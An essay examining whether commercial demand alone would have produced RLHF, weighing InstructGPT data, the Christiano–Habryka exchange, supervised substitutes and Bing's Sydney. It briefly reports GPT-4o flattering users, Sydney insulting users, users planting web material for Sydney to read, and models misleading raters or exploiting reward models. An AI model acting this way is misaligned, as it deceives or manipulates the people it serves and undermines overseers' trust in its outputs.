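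Demand for GPT-4o itself was intense but may have come from few users. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) puts at about 100,000 people, and many of them protested. But GPT-4o had stopped being the default six months earlier, so the figure leaves out anyone who had liked being flattered but did not seek out the old model.

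## Would product teams have built RLHF without safety researchers?

They would almost certainly have built it eventually. It is much less clear that they would have done so by about 2022, and they might have been content with something simpler. For the market-demand claim to hold, four things have to be true:

1. Companies wanted what RLHF delivers.
2. They had the parts to build it.
3. No cheaper substitute would have satisfied them.
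4. Without the safety researchers, they would have put the parts together only a little later than OpenAI did.

The evidence for demand and for the parts is good. Most of the disagreement is about substitutes and timing.

### What companies wanted

Microsoft, Google, Meta and Baidu all had people judge chatbot replies before ChatGPT existed, so they clearly wanted bots that behaved better than a raw language model. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model, which was tuned with RLHF, to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was first given a few examples of good answers. Labellers even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A model less than a hundredth of the size is far cheaper to run, so the savings on computing alone could have justified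 paying the raters.

Customers would have noticed other improvements too. In tasks such as summarising a document, where the answer should use only what is in the source, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also wrote about 25% fewer toxic replies than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, though it did no better on two tests of social bias. RLHF made the model worse at some standard language tests, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original pre-training into the reinforcement learning.

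Jessica Dai is suspicious of RLHF because of its commercial appeal. In The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, she argues that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise", and that RLHF is almost exactly suited to building better products. She jokes that focus groups were the original RLHF. "Helpful, honest and harmless", the standard that OpenAI and Anthropic use for their models, is also a good description of a chatbot people will pay for, and Anthropic advertises it. Dai thinks such methods mostly make a chatbot sound good, and that preventing a catastrophe is a different problem.

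If she is right, the case for demand is very strong. But a method can suit product teams perfectly even if they didn't think of it, and her examples are companies that already had RLHF. Her argument also makes it harder to explain why none of the chatbot teams at Google, Meta and Baidu had used RLHF to train a generator before ChatGPT came out, if it was so obviously good for business.

### Why nobody else had put the parts together

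The components of RLHF were publicly known, and LaMDA and Diamante each combined most of them. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used, was a general-purpose method published in 2017.

Many researchers doubted that the approach was practical. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. This is one person's memory, and it makes his own work look more original. But Google researchers were still raising practical objections to reinforcement learning on individual words in August 2022, when InstructGPT was already on sale.

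Christiano had a reason to continue that a product team would not have had. He expected RLHF to fail on very capable systems, because people cannot always tell whether an action will have good consequences. He wanted to work on fixes such as iterated amplification, in which people use AI systems to help them judge harder tasks. All the fixes involved learning from expensive human feedback, so he needed basic RLHF first. His colleague Geoffrey Irving wanted RLHF as a step towards debate, in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge.

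That motive mattered because the early results on language were poor. In mid-2017 Christiano and Alec Radford, who later led the work on GPT-2, built a prototype using an older type of language model, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped for a full version in the first half of 2018, but Irving's team finished one in 2019, after building a good deal of infrastructure while colleagues built GPT-2. Christiano later took over the team and improved the method until it seemed ready for products, and Ryan Lowe led the work of applying it.

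A product manager could reasonably have cancelled this project in 2017, because the prototype was disappointing, the labels were expensive, and there was no chatbot business to pay for them. A product team could have started in 2020 instead, when better language models had removed most of the early difficulties. Christiano concedes that much of the follow-up work to RLHF did not work well even on GPT-3, so safety researchers could have left the method to others and spent the time on something else.

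### Christiano and Habryka

The most detailed argument about whether others would have built RLHF took place in the comments under Christiano's post, and began as a dispute over whether his work had done harm. Critics in the safety community said RLHF had sped up dangerous progress by making AI more profitable. Both the harm and the achievement would be small if others were about to build it anyway.

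Christiano thought RLHF was certain to arrive sooner or later. His team had worked on it before it mattered much commercially, but he was "pretty skeptical that no one else would do RLHF" once it did. If companies hadn't adopted it, he thought the most likely reason would have been that "hackier alternatives" worked just as well.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, disagreed. He pointed out that no other lab focused on making AI more capable had set up its own RLHF pipeline by the time ChatGPT came out. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Habryka said a year and a half passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but it was about two and a half years, from mid-2020 to November 2022. The longer gap strengthens his argument, since rivals had more time to build a pipeline.

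The two also disagreed about what counts as an independent team. Christiano's best example was John Schulman, lead author of the PPO paper, because he believed Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, had moved to language models after GPT-3's success, and in Christiano's view would "pretty obviously" have tried RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was unconvinced because Schulman had safety motives too and worked at the same company. He wanted to see a team at another organisation that had not been influenced by Christiano's circle.

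The teams behind LaMDA, BlenderBot and Diamante are the obvious candidates for having built RLHF without safety researchers, but none of them had taken the last step to RLHF, and the Diamante team had read OpenAI's papers in any case. Habryka's description of the industry fits chatbot teams well, at least as an account of what had happened by November 2022.

Companies' neglect of RLHF in 2021 is hard to interpret. Habryka, who said he might be misremembering, recalled Christiano arguing that RLHF could not be a big commercial opportunity, because if it were, more people would already have been working on it. Habryka thought ChatGPT had refuted this. I think either RLHF was worth a lot to companies in 2021 and they missed it, or it was worth little and they were right to leave it alone. Both possibilities count against the strict claim that market demand would have produced RLHF, because in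 neither case were companies about to develop it. The second fits much better with the looser claim that companies would have found some other way to make chatbots polite and useful.

### How good were the substitutes?

The InstructGPT paper (Ouyang et al.) compares RLHF with the simplest substitute, supervised fine-tuning on answers that labellers had written. Labellers preferred the RLHF model to the largest supervised model 73.4% of the time.

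The RLHF model clearly won, but the supervised model was still better about one time in four, and it was not the strongest possible alternative to RLHF. OpenAI had trained it on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The RLHF model started from that training and also learned from rankings of answers to 33,000 more prompts. A company that didn't know about RLHF could have spent the same money on more demonstrations or used the rankings in some other way.

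Fine-tuning on public data was cheaper than RLHF but worked less well. Other researchers, including a team at Google, had fine-tuned models on public collections of language tasks rewritten as instructions, which required no new human ratings. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on two of these collections, FLAN and T0, and the resulting models beat the supervised baseline only 29.8% and 26.8% of the time, respectively. The public collections leaned toward classifying text and answering questions from a supplied passage, but only about 6% of the customer prompts in OpenAI's sample asked for either. Almost half asked the model to write something. A company relying on public data would soon have found that it needed its own raters.

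A tougher comparison is between two models that OpenAI sold to developers in 2022. Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, citing OpenAI's documentation, say the company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, and trained text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. One commenter found 002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT much better from its release, while another thought ChatGPT was about as good as 003.

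None of this isolates the effect of RLHF. The commenters pointed out that OpenAI might have changed the pre-training data or added other kinds of training between the two models. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on whole conversations, which would have helped it in a chat regardless of the training algorithm.

The method behind text-davinci-002 is still the most important substitute for RLHF, because product teams were already close to it. Meta's BlenderBot researchers trained a bot on the replies their reward model scored highest, and the LaMDA team did something similar with existing conversations. Some of Christiano's commenters called the text-davinci-002 method a type of reinforcement learning, since the model writes replies, people reward some of them, and training makes those more likely. Others objected to this use of the term.

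The later Chinese results don't settle the question. Alibaba's RRHF did about as well as PPO, but it can use a reward model to rank replies, so it doesn't support the argument that companies could have done without one. Zhipu and DeepSeek both reported gains from reinforcement learning, but neither compared it with the best alternative.

Comparing average quality may also understate RLHF's value, because a company worried about its reputation might pay a lot for a small reduction in terrible replies. One commenter guessed that RLHF is only modestly better than supervised fine-tuning at producing good replies, but considerably better at avoiding bad ones. Habryka similarly said that RLHF gave developers finer control over what a chatbot would say on controversial subjects, which had been the biggest problem with earlier bots.

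Cost pushes companies in the same direction. Sample-and-rank is cheap to set up but expensive to run. A service that answers 10 million messages a day and drafts 16 candidates for each has to generate 160 million replies, and users never see 150 million of them. Once a chatbot is popular, its owner has a strong reason to train the model so that its first draft is as good as the best of the 16, either by imitating the winning drafts or through RLHF. This is probably the best argument that a purely commercial team would have arrived at something like RLHF, but it applies only to a company with a popular chatbot built on a large generator, which neither Google nor Meta had before ChatGPT.

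### Was Bing Chat a chatbot without RLHF?

In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine, internally named Sydney. Users soon posted conversations in which it argued with and insulted them. People had been trying to provoke ChatGPT for more than two months by then, with less extreme results.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Sydney was an early version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample conversations, without RLHF. Microsoft later confirmed that Bing ran on GPT-4. Habryka took the guess about training as evidence for his side of the argument because, if Gwern was right, Microsoft had tried the next best method after RLHF for several months and ended up with a product that Habryka called "economically unviable".

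A commenter in the same thread accepted Gwern's account but concluded instead that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself often, while text-davinci-002 and LaMDA did not, even though neither had been through RLHF. On this view, Sydney shows what careless supervised fine-tuning produces but is little evidence of what careful supervised fine-tuning would produce. Habryka thought this was plausible but doubted it. He offered to bet that Sydney would still fail much more badly than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with more supervised training alone.

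Microsoft has said little that would settle the matter. On 1 March 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, wrote on Twitter that Bing's new conversation modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", among other changes. So Microsoft was using RLHF for at least some versions of Bing two or three weeks after the trouble began. Gwern inferred that it had not used RLHF before, but Parakhin did not say so.

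Parakhin had another explanation for the worst conversations. In long chats, the model lost track of who had said what, and it continued the argument if the user was arguing. Microsoft's quick fix was to limit conversations to five turns. Sydney also read web pages while it talked, and some users tried to plant material for it to find. The two chatbots differed in so many ways that we can't tell from their behaviour how much of Sydney's trouble came from missing RLHF.

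The episode is more informative about Microsoft's priorities. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing out a chatbot based on an unreleased GPT-4 without more training, saying it would take time to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses. Microsoft launched anyway. It was trying to take search users from Google, and it evidently cared more about launching early than about the chatbot's politeness.

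Parakhin also said that Sydney had run in several markets, mainly India and Indonesia, for a year without any complaints of this kind. The earliest version used a weaker model. Companies may therefore not feel much need for better tuning until they have a powerful model and a large, mischievous audience. Christiano expected something like this when he wrote that RLHF becomes more important over time, and that it becomes more certain that somebody will do it.

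### Safety staff also helped to scale language models

Without the safety researchers, the scaling of language models would have gone differently too. Dario Amodei, who managed Christiano at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, said in a conversation with his fellow founders that they had scaled up language models because the existing ones "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". Another founder added that the scaling work belonged to the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI. The team thought that forecasting AI trends would help people take AI and safety seriously.

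Founders can remember a company's past as more purposeful than it was, and other people supplied much of what scaling needed. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind all these models, while working on translation. Christiano says Radford's work on generative pre-training, which led to the GPT series, had nothing to do with alignment. But he thinks the argument that safety-minded people did harm is stronger for their involvement in training language models than for anything about RLHF.

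This makes "at about the same time" ambiguous. Suppose that without the safety researchers, a model as good as GPT-3 had appeared in mid-2022 instead of mid-2020, and RLHF in January 2025 instead of January 2022. RLHF would have been three years late by the calendar but only one year late relative to the models, because companies would have had a GPT-3-class model without it for two and a half years instead of a year and a half. The later dates are invented, but the same ambiguity affects any estimate. The market-demand claim is about calendar dates. Someone worried about powerful models that nobody has learned to tune should care more about the delay relative to the models.

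In one fictional version of this alternative history, nobody worries about losing control of AI, OpenAI and DeepMind never exist, and language models spread quietly through back offices from 2025. Companies have little interest in human preference data because it is expensive and the compliance department can add a list of blocked words later. Customers have to deal with the model's tone themselves. Reinforcement learning from human preferences eventually appears, and vendors market it as "variance control".

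The scenario's author says it is not evidence, and it is a poor match for how companies actually handled preference data. Microsoft was paying for labels by 2018, Google collected tens of thousands for LaMDA, and neither seems to have needed a fear of runaway AI as a reason. The scenario is more believable for companies that sell language models to other businesses, because they can leave their customers to deal with rude replies. It also shows that much of the answer depends on what else its author removes besides safety researchers.

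### What would a delay have meant?

Google's chatbot team had still not used RLHF in January 2022, more than two years after OpenAI published the method for language models. This is the best clue to how long RLHF might have been delayed without safety researchers, because Google would probably not have invented the method any faster than it adopted it.

This may exaggerate the delay. Google had no public chatbot until 2023, so it felt little pressure to improve one. Once it had a competitor, it adopted RLHF within about a year. Another company might also have launched a popular chatbot trained by imitation and then looked for ways to improve it. A delay of one to three years seems a reasonable guess, though the record doesn't rule out a shorter or longer one.

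If RLHF had arrived a year later, the public might hardly have noticed. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. In his view, it succeeded because it was easy to use and built for ordinary people, who had not realised how much language models had improved. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. If he is right, the delay could have meant a year of chatbots like Sydney, or of companies too nervous to release any.

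Both men also estimated how much ChatGPT had hastened the arrival of much more powerful AI. Habryka thought it had added about $10 billion to investment in the field, which Christiano accepted once he understood that Habryka put total investment at $200–500 billion a year. Christiano guessed that without the release, powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he expected the extra money to go to the most ambitious projects and to draw Google and Microsoft into a race. These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF accounts for only part of them. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had hastened powerful AI by a few days.

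A delay of several years would have mattered more to alignment research than to customers. Christiano argues that researchers need to build the basic method before they can study how it fails. Without RLHF, they would have had fewer realistic examples of models misleading their raters or exploiting a reward model, and would have first met these problems in more capable systems. Critics reply that RLHF hides problems by removing their visible symptoms, and that a slower industry would have given everyone more time. Christiano answers that progress held back this way tends to return later and faster, when people discover that they have underestimated what the models can do.

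The delay probably could not have lasted indefinitely. By 2025 companies were using reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and the commercial value is obvious. A team that can do this can get something very close to RLHF just by replacing the checking program with a model of human preferences. However, those companies had learned to run reinforcement learning on language models partly by doing RLHF, and DeepSeek's GRPO began as a version of PPO that needed fewer computing resources. Without that experience, training on checkable answers might have come later too.
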